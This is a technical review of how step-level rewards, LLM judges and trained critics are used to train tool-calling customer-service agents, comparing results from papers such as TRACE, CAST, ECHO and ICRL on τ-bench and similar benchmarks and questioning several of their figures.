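The abstract's gain of "over 6%" comes from the last row, where training also included maths problems to keep the model in the habit of checking its own reasoning. The judge alone added 2.6 points, or about three of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks. Adding maths problems without the judge left test success about the same as with GRPO, so the judge and the maths problems seem to work best together.

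These gains came from adding up the step scores. Tan and colleagues also tried applying each score at the end of its own step with PPO, but training became unstable and the reward fell below plain PPO's. Spreading a single total evenly over the run worked much better. They suspect that step-by-step assignment relies too heavily on the judge being right and penalizes steps after the major mistake too little. TARL is therefore good evidence for grading failed runs more finely, but if anything it counts against using a judge to assign credit within a run.

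A judge can also answer a narrower question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, ask GPT-5 Nano whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model couldn't answer the question without that tool. The reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R - 0.5\,n_{\text{unnecessary}}$$

so three unnecessary calls cost more than a correct answer earns.

They designed this penalty to stop agents from calling a tool because of an irrelevant cue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which typically call for web search, and 500 maths questions, which typically call for Python. Every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that looked like a web-index label. After training without the penalty, adding the tag to grade-school maths problems raised the web search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. The pass-or-fail reward could not prevent this, because an agent can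 run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. With the penalty, the search rate was 0.2% with or without the tag, and accuracy on tagged problems was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the penalty.

But Yang and colleagues report results for the penalized agents only on maths questions, where searching is never useful. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good on these questions. They also trained each condition only once.

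Scoring a call by whether it is necessary doesn't catch the mistake in the exchange task. The agent can't change the order without the modifying tool, so the premature call counts as necessary and gets no penalty. The judge receives only the original question, the tool and its input, so it couldn't tell from the history that the call came too early.

### Credit without a judge

If a task has a short known answer, a trainer can measure progress by how predictable that answer has become. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do this for agents that search through documents. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model. After each tool result, it computes the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, given the run so far. Call this ℓ_k after k tool calls. The remaining gap is d_k = −ℓ_k + ε, where ε is a small constant, and the credit for the next tool call is

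$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap at any step earns log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the gap starts at 4.1. A search returns some links and lowers the gap to 4.0, which earns 0.02. Opening the right document lowers it to 1.0 and earns 1.39. A misleading page then raises it to 2.0, for a credit of −0.69. The credits add up to log(4.1/2.0), or 0.72, which depends only on the first and last gap. Extra calls that leave the gap unchanged earn nothing.

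The search in this example gets almost no credit, although it made the next step possible. Tao and colleagues therefore average each step's credit with those of the next two steps, with less weight on later steps, which raises the search's credit to 0.28. Steps near the end also get a share of the outcome advantage. The advantage for a tool call is the ordinary GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times this step credit. In a group where every run fails, the GRPO part is zero, but the step credit still produces an update.

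On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions over a fixed set of documents, the results in percent were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| GRPO on the outcome reward | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| GRPO with step credit | 35.6 | 42.6 |

This is the cleanest comparison in favour of step scores, because the data, tools, final reward and starting model were the same, and the gain appeared at both model sizes and on three other benchmarks. But the gain is easily lost. In the ablations, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.6% as Tao and colleagues increased the weight of the step credit, then fell to 31.1% as they increased it further. Looking too far ahead lowered accuracy to 28.9%, below plain GRPO. These are single runs, but the pattern makes sense, because the frozen model's estimates are useful as a supplement to the final reward and harmful once they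 outweigh it.

Other methods compare outcomes more directly. *TL-GRPO* (2026) describes one, GiGPO, which groups steps taken from the same state in different runs and compares what followed. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, it scored below GRPO at both sizes, possibly because search transcripts, like customer conversations, rarely return to an identical state.

There is also a score that needs no answer key at the level of steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, found that after good tool calls a model's entropy tends to fall, meaning that it becomes less uncertain about its next words. Their reward for a tool call is

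$$r = F_1\,(1+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{entropy fell}])$$

where F₁ measures how well the final answer matches the correct one. Average accuracy on five reasoning datasets rose from 38.9% with GRPO to 42.4% for a 7B model, which also made about twice as many tool calls. But multiplying by F₁ means that every call in a completely failed run scores 0, so this reward does nothing for the correct steps in such runs. Becoming more certain also isn't the same as being right. After the premature modification, the tool returns a success message, which would probably lower the agent's uncertainty.

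TRACE avoids that problem but needs the answer to be a short text. In customer service, however, the target is a database state, which the agent reaches through several calls and a conversation. Tao and colleagues say it's unclear whether their measure is reliable for long or structured outputs.

### An airline agent that got worse with more feedback

The most detailed account of step scores failing on customer service comes from Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained two models on the original τ-bench airline tasks and tested them on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with four attempts at each. (They describe the two sets as non-overlapping. τ²-bench took over its airline domain from τ-bench, so that deserves a check.)

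The first set of rewards looked sensible. A call that matched the reference solution exactly got 1.0, and one with the right tool and some of the right arguments got between 0.5 and 0.99. A read-only call, such as looking up a reservation, got 0.3. A call that changed the database but wasn't in the reference got 0.1. A message got 0, an error got −0.1 and a duplicate call got −0.2.

These results are for the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. MT-GRPO, from *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design*, is a version of GRPO with a separate advantage for each step.

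| Training | Training steps | Success | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% | not given |
| GRPO, sparse reward | 480 | 54.0% | 30% |
| MT-GRPO, sparse reward | 60 | 68.0% | 44% |
| MT-GRPO, hand-set step rewards | 187 | 54.0% | 28% |
| Hand-set step rewards, revised advantage | 251 | 56.5% | 32% |
| Calibrated step rewards | not given | 69.5% | 53% |

The hand-set rewards left the agent 14 points behind the sparse ones and 4 points behind the model it started from. Modecrua and colleagues trace part of this to what they call *advantage misalignment*, in which a step with a positive reward ends up with a negative advantage. In MT-GRPO, the advantage of step k in run i is

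$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^{I}_{i,l} + A^{O}_i$$

K is the number of steps. A^I is a step's reward, normalized against the rewards at the same position in the group's other runs, and A^O is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final outcome.

Take a useful reservation lookup in a run that later fails. Its reward is 0.3, but the other runs often do a lookup at that point too, so after normalization its own advantage averages only about +0.05. If two of the group's four runs succeed, the mean outcome is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.577, which gives each failed run an outcome advantage of −0.5/0.577, or −0.87. The total is

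$$0.05 - 0.87 = -0.82$$

before counting the steps that follow. The update makes the lookup less likely, even though the reward was supposed to encourage it.

The arithmetic is right, but the defect is less serious than it sounds. Plain GRPO would have given that lookup an advantage of −0.87. The lookups in the group's two successful runs get +0.87, and over many runs the positive and negative advantages cancel. A negative advantage in a failed run does harm only if lookups are more common in failed runs than in successful ones, and the data behind the calibration suggest they aren't.

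### How the calibration works

Iterative Reward Calibration replaces intuition with counts from logged runs. The procedure has four parts:

1. Collect runs from the current agent (5,952 in this case) and sort every step into a category, such as "exact match" or "read-only", by comparing it with the reference solution.
2. For each category, measure the correlation between its presence in a run and the run's success.
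3. Make the category's reward proportional to that correlation, or zero if the correlation is too weak.
4. Compute the resulting advantages and check that each category's average has the intended sign. If one doesn't, adjust the rewards and repeat.

Two or three rounds were enough. The first produced these figures, with the gap in percentage points:

| Category | Successful runs | Failed runs | Gap | Reward |
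|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 68.4% | 1.3% | +67.1 | stays at 1.0 |
| Partial match | 54.2% | 45.8% | +8.4 | stays at 0.5 or more |
| Read-only | 50.1% | 50.0% | +0.1 | 0.3 → 0 |
| Other database change | 1.0% | 2.6% | −1.6 | 0.1 → −0.1 |
| Error | 12.0% | 88.0% | −76.0 | stays at −0.1 |

The reward for read-only calls went to zero because they were equally common in successful and failed runs. Lookups are still useful, since an agent can hardly cancel a reservation without looking it up, but nearly every run includes them, so their presence doesn't help predict success. Rewarding them therefore uses part of each update on something that doesn't separate good runs from bad ones. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) has a similar rule for agents that operate a computer, excluding read-only and repeated calls from its tool bonus.

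The final rewards don't follow the procedure closely. Errors have a gap of −76 and other database changes a gap of −1.6, yet both get a reward of −0.1. The percentages also seem to mix two measures, since only three of the rows add up to about 100. And a correlation can't show that a kind of step causes success. Errors may be common in failed runs partly because hard tasks lead to both errors and failure.

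The method for matching calls to the reference also needed fixing, because equivalent calls can have their arguments in a different order or a number written as text. Modecrua and colleagues report that a better comparison function removed 23.5% of false positives.

They also changed the advantage formula:

$$D_{i,k} = r_{i,k} + \gamma\, r_{i,k+1} + \dots + \gamma^{K-k} R_i, \qquad A_{i,k} = \text{norm}(D_{i,k}) + \lambda A^{O}_i$$

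Here r is a step's reward, R is the final outcome, and D adds up everything from step k onwards, with later rewards counting for less. norm(D) is D normalized within the group. The discount γ is 0.9, so ten steps before the end the outcome counts for only 0.35 of its full value. The weight λ is 0.3, which shrinks the −0.87 in the example to −0.26. In simulations on the logged runs, the new formula left no category with the wrong sign. But it also lowered the correlation between advantage and task success, which is what the developer wants, from 0.84 to 0.49. Combined with the hand-set rewards, the formula reached 56.5%, which is below the untrained model.

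### Whether denser rewards caused the drop

Modecrua and colleagues conclude that badly designed step rewards can seriously damage an agent, but their own breakdown of the results makes this hard to establish. They attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap to the learning rate, which was 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the sparse run and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the one with hand-set rewards. They attribute another 25% to updates spent on uninformative steps and 5% to misalignment. Because they report no rerun of the hand-set rewards at the higher learning rate, this split is itself an estimate.

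If the only reward is the final outcome, the step terms in the MT-GRPO formula vanish, leaving GRPO. Yet the sparse run labelled GRPO scored 54% and the one labelled MT-GRPO scored 68%, a gap as large as the one between the sparse and hand-set rewards. The difference may come from the length of training, 480 steps against 60. Another possibility is that the "sparse" MT-GRPO reward included some credit for matching the reference. Modecrua and colleagues report that 86% of its live updates fell on steps where the runs differed in reference calls. An outcome-only reward couldn't produce this pattern, because it gives every step in a run the same advantage.

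The smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, provides something closer to a fair test:

| Rewards | Learning rate | Training steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 63.8% |
| Outcome only | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 64.6% |
| Hand-set | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 116 | 57.3% |
| Calibrated | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 180 | 59.1–66.7% |
| Calibrated | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 62.0% |
| Calibrated, with new argument matching and prompt | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 430 | 68.0% |

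The second calibrated run scored 62.0%, lower than the outcome-only run's 64.6%, with the same learning rate, number of steps and penalty for drifting from the starting model. The headline result for this model, 66.7%, is the highest in a range whose lowest result is below the untrained model's score. The best run overall also used a new prompt. However, the outcome-only agent declined sharply after step 70, while one calibrated run was still doing well at step 430, so calibrated rewards may make long training safer.

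For the larger model, calibration beat the sparse reward by 1.5 points, or three conversations out of 200, which is well within sampling error. The reported gain in pass^4 is larger, from 44% to 53%, but 53% can't have come from the stated test. With 50 tasks and four attempts at each, pass^4 must be a multiple of 2%.

At both sizes, the agent trained with hand-set step rewards was worse. Before training on any step score, it is worth counting how often each kind of step occurs in successful and failed runs, which takes very little effort. The experiments don't show that dense rewards are worse than sparse ones, or that calibrated rewards are better.

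### What WebAgent-R1 tested

*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did not compare sparse and dense rewards, although Modecrua and colleagues cite it as finding that sparse outcome rewards outperform dense rewards for web navigation, in line with their own results. All the reinforcement learning in *WebAgent-R1* used a binary reward for completing the task, and the paper mentions finer rewards for intermediate steps only as a possible extension.

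Their results do show that a binary reward can substantially improve a model from a good starting point. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 test tasks on realistic websites, imitating demonstrations raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate from 6.1% to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.9%. Imitation raised Llama-3.1-8B from 8.5% to 20.6%. That model's reinforcement learning run reached 44.8%, but it started from a different checkpoint, released with an earlier method called WebRL. When Wei and colleagues skipped the demonstrations and trained the 3B model directly with reinforcement learning, it got slightly worse. They think it produced too many malformed actions to earn rewards, which is when step scores would help most.

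By contrast, *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), which presents one of the methods that Modecrua and colleagues build on, reports clear gains from rewarding individual turns instead of whole runs, with the same data and infrastructure. Its tasks were maths and code, which involve no customer, so it doesn't settle the question for service agents either.

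### What a score leaves out

In the exchange task, a scorer can easily misjudge the decisive step, which is the premature call. The call uses the right tool. If its order number and payment method match the reference but its two lists of items don't, two of its four arguments are right, and the partial-match rule gives it 0.75. Calibration would keep that reward, because partial matches are slightly more common in successful runs. TARL's judge is given the reference solution, so it would be more likely to assign −1.

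Suppose the scorer does assign −1. The same call would be correct if the customer wanted only one exchange. It is wrong here because the shop allows one modification per order and the customer has more to ask for. The −1 conveys neither fact, so the policy has to infer the condition by comparing many runs in which the call scored well with many in which it scored badly. In the meantime, the penalty may make the policy less likely to modify orders at all. A written critique can state both facts in one sentence.

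The number also doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. At this point, an agent might make the bad call 80% of the time, ask the customer to confirm again 10% of the time, hand over to a human 6% of the time and ask the right question, "anything else?", 4% of the time. If training halves the probability of the call and the other options keep their proportions, the agent will ask for confirmation 30% of the time, hand over 18% of the time and ask the right question 12% of the time. Only 8 of the 40 percentage points taken from the bad call go to the right question.

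## Building a critic for tool calls

A sentence explaining why a premature tool call was wrong is more useful than a reward of −1, as long as the training setup can produce it at the right time and without too many mistakes. Developers have to decide who writes this feedback, when the agent receives it, what the writer may see and what the text should contain.

### Who writes the critique

Error messages from the tools, such as "Error: non-pending order cannot be modified", are critiques that require no extra work and are almost always true. But an error message marks the step where the software stopped the agent, which may come long after the step that caused the trouble, as it does in the exchange task. Tools also enforce only some of the rules. The retail rules tell the agent to get explicit confirmation before it exchanges an item, but the exchange tool runs without it.

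A developer can instead prompt a language model with the rules, the conversation and the proposed action, and ask whether the action is correct. This needs no training data, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, found that a strong proprietary agent became more reliable on τ-bench when a critic reviewed its actions. Open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters matched or outperformed the much larger Claude-4 Sonnet as critics. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, found that prompted critics made a weaker agent much worse. The results may differ because a strong agent is better at disregarding mistaken objections, but this is a guess.

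Training a critic requires examples of good critiques, which Jiang and colleagues collect from the critic itself. They pick tasks that the agent often fails alone, run the agent with the critic, and keep the successful runs in which the critic rejected or revised at least one action. They then train the critic to reproduce its comments from those runs. Like an outcome reward, this method can reinforce mistakes made during a successful run. If the critic made a mistaken objection that the agent ignored or obeyed without harm, the critic still learns to reproduce it.

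### Before the call, after the step or after the run

Critiquing a tool call before it executes can prevent the mistake. In one of Saeidi and colleagues' retail examples, a customer wants to exchange a camera for the model with the most zoom. An untrained Qwen3-8B agent finds the right model but makes the exchange and charges a credit card before asking for confirmation. The customer would rather use PayPal, but the order can no longer be changed, and the run scores 0. In another run of the task, a trained critic rejects the same premature call before it executes because the agent hasn't explained the exchange or gotten the customer's approval.

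Reviewing each action before it runs requires a critic call at every step, plus any revisions. The critic also has to judge the action without seeing its result. A critic that runs after the step can read the tool's output and notice, for instance, that a search returned the wrong customer, but it can't prevent a change the step has already made to the database.

A critic that waits until the end of the run runs only once and can connect an error in the second tool call to the first. But the agent then has to start again, which is practical only in a simulator. Timing also affects the training data. A critique at the end leaves the failed run unchanged, while a correction before a call executes lets the run continue, so the agent can practise later parts of the task that it would rarely reach alone.

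### What the critic may see

Hindsight information makes errors easier to find. A critic given both items or the reference solution can recognize that the first modifying call will ruin the run. But it can also write an unfair critique, such as "The call should have included the second item," when the customer hadn't named that item yet. Training on this critique would teach the agent to guess items. The agent's context already showed that the customer wanted two exchanges, so a fair critique would be that it should ask for the other item first.

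Sometimes the visible history doesn't show whether an action is right. Suppose the customer mentions only one exchange, and in 30% of such conversations a second request for the same order follows. With hindsight, the same call after the same history would be labeled wrong in 30% of cases and right in the rest. A critic trained on those labels but shown only the history can at best learn that the call has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it has to give a firm verdict with reasons, it may invent a second item to justify a "no". A more useful lesson is that the agent can easily ask "anything else?" before making the call.

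CAST tries to use hindsight without judging actions unfairly. Most of the models that label its training data are given the customer's full plan, but their prompts tell them to judge each action only by what has come up in the conversation so far. The model that checks for invented arguments isn't given the plan, so a detail from the plan can't be mistaken for something the customer mentioned. The critic being trained is given only the rules, the tools, the history and the proposed action. This division is sensible, but the other labelling models are restricted only by an instruction, which they may not always follow.

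### Four critiques of the same call

A critique can contain a verdict, the location of the error, the rule that the agent broke and a fix. Here are four critiques of the failed exchange run, from useless to useful:

1. "The agent did not handle this request well. It should pay closer attention to the customer's needs."
2. "The mistake was the first call to the modifying tool."
3. "The first call to the modifying tool was a mistake because the shop allows one modification per order and the customer had asked for two exchanges."
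4. "The first call to the modifying tool was a mistake because the shop allows one modification per order and the customer had asked for two exchanges. Ask for the other item before calling the tool. If both are in the same order, put them in one call."

The first critique gives no more information than a reward of 0, and the second gives no more than a −1 on that call. The third gives the condition under which the call is wrong. The fourth also gives the alternative, and its advice stays correct even if the second item is in another order.

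More detailed feedback can also be wrong in more ways, so a developer who doesn't trust the critic's fixes may do better to ask only for the location and the rule.

### When language feedback beats a reward

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) quantify this ordering in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their example, a learner has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, with m options for each step, and gets one kind of feedback after every attempt. They measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each new attempt's reward could still surprise a learner that has learned from all the earlier feedback. The last column ignores constant factors.

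| Feedback | Difficulty grows as | 10 steps, 5 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | m^L | 9.8 million |
| Position of the first wrong step | m × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

A learner that receives only a pass or fail may have to try nearly every sequence. If it knows the position of the first error, it can try the options for that step until the first error moves to a later step, which takes at most five attempts per step. If it receives a correction, it doesn't need to search within that step.

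They also give an algorithm whose total shortfall over T attempts, compared with always choosing the best action, is at most of the order

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension, and N counts the meaningfully different hypotheses about the task. The total grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per attempt goes to zero.

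The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be among those the learner considers. The learner must also be able to work out what reward each hypothesis implies for an action and recognize when a comment contradicts a hypothesis. Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits the comments at least as well as any other. A critic that makes random errors can still meet this condition, but one that regularly objects to correct refunds cannot, because a false rule against refunds would fit its comments better than the true hypothesis does.

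Xu and colleagues also prove that language feedback is no harder to learn from than a reward, if the comments distinguish any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. Critiques alone may not meet this condition, since a list of small faults can leave unclear whether the run passed. Adding the pass-or-fail result to the critique meets it, which is a good reason to keep the outcome reward when adding a critic.

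The theory covers single-turn problems in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt, not from changes to its weights. The example also has only one acceptable sequence of steps, while customer service has many. The theory therefore supports the ordering of the four critiques, but the ratios in the table don't apply to agent training.

Real comments are also sometimes wrong. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) extracts constraints from comments and tests each one before accepting it. On a recommendation task with at most 20 attempts, this method succeeded 73% of the time, against 42% for the best prompting method it was compared with.

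### How CAST trains a critic and an agent

CAST is a good worked example because it covers every stage, from logged runs to a trained agent. Saeidi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. **Collect runs.** A Qwen3-32B agent attempts each of the 500 training tasks from τ-bench retail five times, with Qwen2.5-72B as the customer. This gives 2,500 runs, including failures.
2. **Label every action.** One prompted model picks out the relevant rules and another the suitable tools. Three checkers then look for hallucinations (such as an order number that appears nowhere in the conversation), rule violations and wrong tools. A final model combines their findings into an explanation and a verdict. An action counts as correct only if it passes all three checks.
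3. **Train the critic.** Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B learns to write the explanation and the verdict without access to the customer's plan.
4. **Collect corrected runs.** The 32B agent attempts each task five more times, and the new critic checks every action before it executes. If the critic rejects an action, the agent reads the explanation and revises.
5. **Train the agent.** A second copy of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B learns to imitate the actions in the runs that scored 1.

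Without the critic, CAST would be *rejection fine-tuning*, which samples many runs and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. CAST adds the critic's corrections to the runs and leaves the critic's comments in the history that the agent reads during training. When the finished agent works alone, those comments are missing, so its history differs from the ones it was trained on.

### What the critics did to a 32B agent

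Saeidi and colleagues tested the critics first with the Qwen3-32B agent, which they left unchanged. The telecom and telehealth tasks come from τ-Trait, an extension of τ-bench with more varied customers. Each cell gives pass^1 and pass^4 in percent:

| Domain | Tasks | No critic | GPT-4.1 as critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 33.0 / 8.2 | 17.0 / 2.6 | 35.0 / 10.0 |
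| Airline | 50 | 29.6 / 15.2 | 29.0 / 16.0 | 26.5 / 12.0 |
| Telecom | 18 | 36.1 / 16.7 | 29.2 / 5.5 | 33.3 / 16.7 |
| Telehealth | 20 | 28.0 / 6.0 | 16.3 / 0.0 | 32.5 / 25.0 |
| Average of domains | | 31.7 / 11.5 | 22.8 / 6.0 | 31.8 / 15.9 |

GPT-4.1's critiques lowered the agent's average success by nearly nine points. Two other prompted critics, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-72B, lowered it to 24.1% and 17.9%. The small trained critic left average success unchanged and raised pass^4 by 4.4 points.

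The reason seems to be false alarms. Of all the actions that GPT-4.1 judged, 46.8% were correct actions that it flagged as faulty, and 24.0% were correct actions that it accepted. The share of correct actions that it flagged is therefore

$$\frac{46.8}{46.8+24.0} = 66\%$$

The same calculation gives 13.6/(13.6 + 62.2), or 18%, for the trained 4B critic and 11.4/(11.4 + 64.7), or 15%, for the 8B critic. In a run with ten correct actions, GPT-4.1 would raise between six and seven false alarms on average, and the trained critics fewer than two. Each false alarm lengthens the conversation and gives the agent a chance to replace a correct action with a wrong one. The comparison is biased toward the trained critics if correctness was judged by the labelling procedure they had learned to imitate.

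The trained critic's gain is less certain than the harm from the prompted critics. All of the net improvement in pass^4 comes from the 20 telehealth tasks. Across the other three domains, pass^4 fell slightly, because the 1.8-point gain on retail was smaller than the 3.2-point loss on airline. Weighting tasks equally, instead of domains, cuts the overall gain from 4.4 points to about 2.

Changing the agent's output format also helped more than adding the critic. The agent in this test wrote its thoughts and actions as text. When Saeidi and colleagues ran the same model without a critic in its built-in function-calling format, it reached 35.0% pass^4 on telehealth and averaged 31.7% pass^1 and 19.2% pass^4 across the four domains. Some of the errors the critic fixed may therefore have come from the text format.

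With the 8B critic, the 32B agent's average pass^4 is higher still, at 19.5%. But the fine-tuned 8B agent's results with this critic are identical, to the decimal, in all four domains. Such different agents are unlikely to match so exactly, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

### Whether the corrected runs made a better agent

The fine-tuned agents provide the more direct test of critiques as a training signal. All the training used retail tasks, so the airline column measures how well the result carries over. Each cell again gives pass^1 and pass^4:

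| Agent | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.2 / 6.1 | 32.5 / 24.0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 27.6 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 8.0 |
| CAST, working alone | 26.1 / 16.5 | 19.0 / 12.0 |
| CAST, with the 4B critic | 28.3 / 9.6 | 27.5 / 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 14.1 / 5.2 | 13.5 / 8.0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 27.6 / 12.2 | 14.0 / 6.0 |
| CAST, working alone | 30.0 / 14.8 | 9.5 / 6.0 |

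On retail tasks, the 4B agent scored 1.5 points higher on pass^1 with plain rejection fine-tuning than with CAST, but 4.3 points lower on pass^4, a difference of about five tasks. The 8B agent scored higher with CAST on both measures, by 2.4 and 2.6 points. This is weak evidence that training on corrected runs produces more consistent behaviour than training on ordinary successful ones.

The airline results are worse. After training, the 4B agent fell from 32.5% to 19.0%, and the 8B agent fell from 13.5% to 9.5%. Rejection fine-tuning lowered the 4B agent's score even further, so critiques can't be the whole cause. The cause is probably training on a single shop's rules. A developer whose agent has to work under several sets of rules should test on all of them, because the retail results alone would not have revealed these drops.

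Adding the critic back at test time raised the 4B agent's retail pass^1 by 2.2 points but cut its pass^4 from 16.5% to 9.6%, even though the method is meant to improve reliability. This may be because the critic's false alarms fall on different steps each time, which would make repeated attempts at the same task less alike.

Saeidi and colleagues also report that the CAST agents keep a rejected action about half as often as agents without the training. They count this as an advantage, which it is when the critic is right. But when the critic objects to 18% of correct actions, an agent that gives way more easily also abandons more good actions. *ReCrit* (2026) addresses this by basing the reward on how the critique changed the answer. This distinguishes correcting a wrong answer from giving up a right answer for a wrong one, whereas an ordinary reward would depend only on the final answer.

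Adding rounds of revision also stops helping after a point. The 32B agent had its best pass^4 when it could revise a rejected action up to three times, and the 4B CAST agent had its best with up to four. Further rounds used more tokens and made the agents less reliable.

### Why a fixed critic goes stale

CAST trains its critic once, on the mistakes of one agent. If the agent keeps learning, its mistakes change. Early in training, it might call tools with missing arguments, and general advice about the tools is useful. Later, it might handle single requests well and fail only when two requests interact. A critic trained only on the early mistakes will then repeat advice the agent already follows or criticize things that are no longer wrong.

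Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, present ECHO, which trains the critic alongside the agent. The agent attempts a task and gets a score s₀. The critic reads the run and the score and writes eight separate critiques. For each one, the agent tries the task again with that critique in its prompt and gets a new score s₁. GRPO then updates the agent on its eight new scores and the critic on eight rewards of the form

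$$r = \ln\frac{1-s_0+0.1}{1-s_1+0.1}$$

This makes improvements near the top of the scale count for more. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, compared with 0.05 for going from 0.10 to 0.15. Because GRPO compares critiques of the same run, the starting score cancels out, and the formula only changes the spacing between the new scores. When tasks are scored 0 or 1, as in τ-bench, the formula therefore only rewards critiques that led to a success.

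Li and colleagues tested ECHO on an online shop (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and search questions (DeepSearch). They also ran it with a critic that never changes:

| Model and training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
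| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 | 74.1 |
| Frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 | 73.0 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 | 79.0 |

With a frozen critic, the average gain over plain GRPO disappeared, and both models did about ten points worse on the science tasks. Training the critic too gave the best result in every column, but took 11% to 25% more time than GRPO.

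The critiques add to the gain beyond what a second attempt alone provides. Late in training on WebShop, a retry with a critique raised the score by 7.5 points, while a retry without one raised it by 0.2. The critiques also became more specific. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 13% of them as pointing to a precise error early in training and 42% late in training.

The frozen-critic test doesn't isolate staleness, though, because the frozen critic was an ordinary model with no training as a critic and may have been poor from the start. The training curves on WebShop fit the staleness account better, since the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later. A cleaner test would be to train a critic alongside the agent, freeze it halfway and see whether progress slows.

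### Rewarding the critic for what the agent does next

ECHO rewards a critique based on whether it helps the agent's second attempt. This requires no labels, but the reward is noisy because the second attempt can succeed by luck or fail despite good advice. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that this indirect reward alone often produces unsatisfactory critics, so it trains them in two stages. On maths problems, an agent that revised its answers with the resulting critic scored 8.62 points higher than an agent trained directly with reinforcement learning. A single critiqued answer also beat a majority vote over 12 answers from the directly trained agent.

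*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO's reward predictions were unstable. PPO has to predict the eventual reward from each point in the critique, but a critique's value depends on the whole text. GRPO, which compares complete critiques, worked better.

*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both agent and critic, with different prompts. When the agent fails, the critic writes a critique and the agent tries again. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the new attempt succeeds. Otherwise its reward is the change in score, which is zero on tasks scored pass or fail.

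The finished agent has to work without critiques, so ICRL removes the critique from the prompt before it trains on the new attempt. It then weights each token by

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid q, c, y_{<t})}$$

with a maximum of 2. Here q is the task, c the critique and y_t the token. The numerator is the probability of the token without the critique, and the denominator is its probability with it.

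Suppose the agent asks "anything else?" 4% of the time on its own and 80% of the time after reading the critique. The decisive token gets a weight of 0.04/0.80, or 0.05, so the weight is lowest where the critique made the most difference. Because the question now comes up 20 times as often, the total push towards it is still about the same as the agent's own rare successes would have provided, but spread over many small updates instead of a few large ones. The low weight also protects the agent from copying text that makes sense only to someone who has read the critique.

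These are the average scores on shopping, household and search tasks, and on maths:

| Training | Agent tasks, Qwen3-4B | Agent tasks, Qwen3-8B | Maths, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.9 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

Critique-GRPO, an earlier method, also trains on critiques but keeps the critic fixed. On the agent tasks, it achieves most of ICRL's improvement over GRPO, and ICRL scores only 1.1 and 1.2 points higher. The trained critic can't account for all of that difference, because removing the token weights alone lowered ICRL's overall average by 2.0 points. Lin and colleagues don't report a version of ICRL with a fixed critic.

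In ECHO's experiments, a fixed critic gave no average gain over GRPO, but here a fixed critic gained 6.7 and 3.8 points on the agent tasks. The models and training procedures differ, so the harm from a stale critic probably depends on how the agent uses the critiques.

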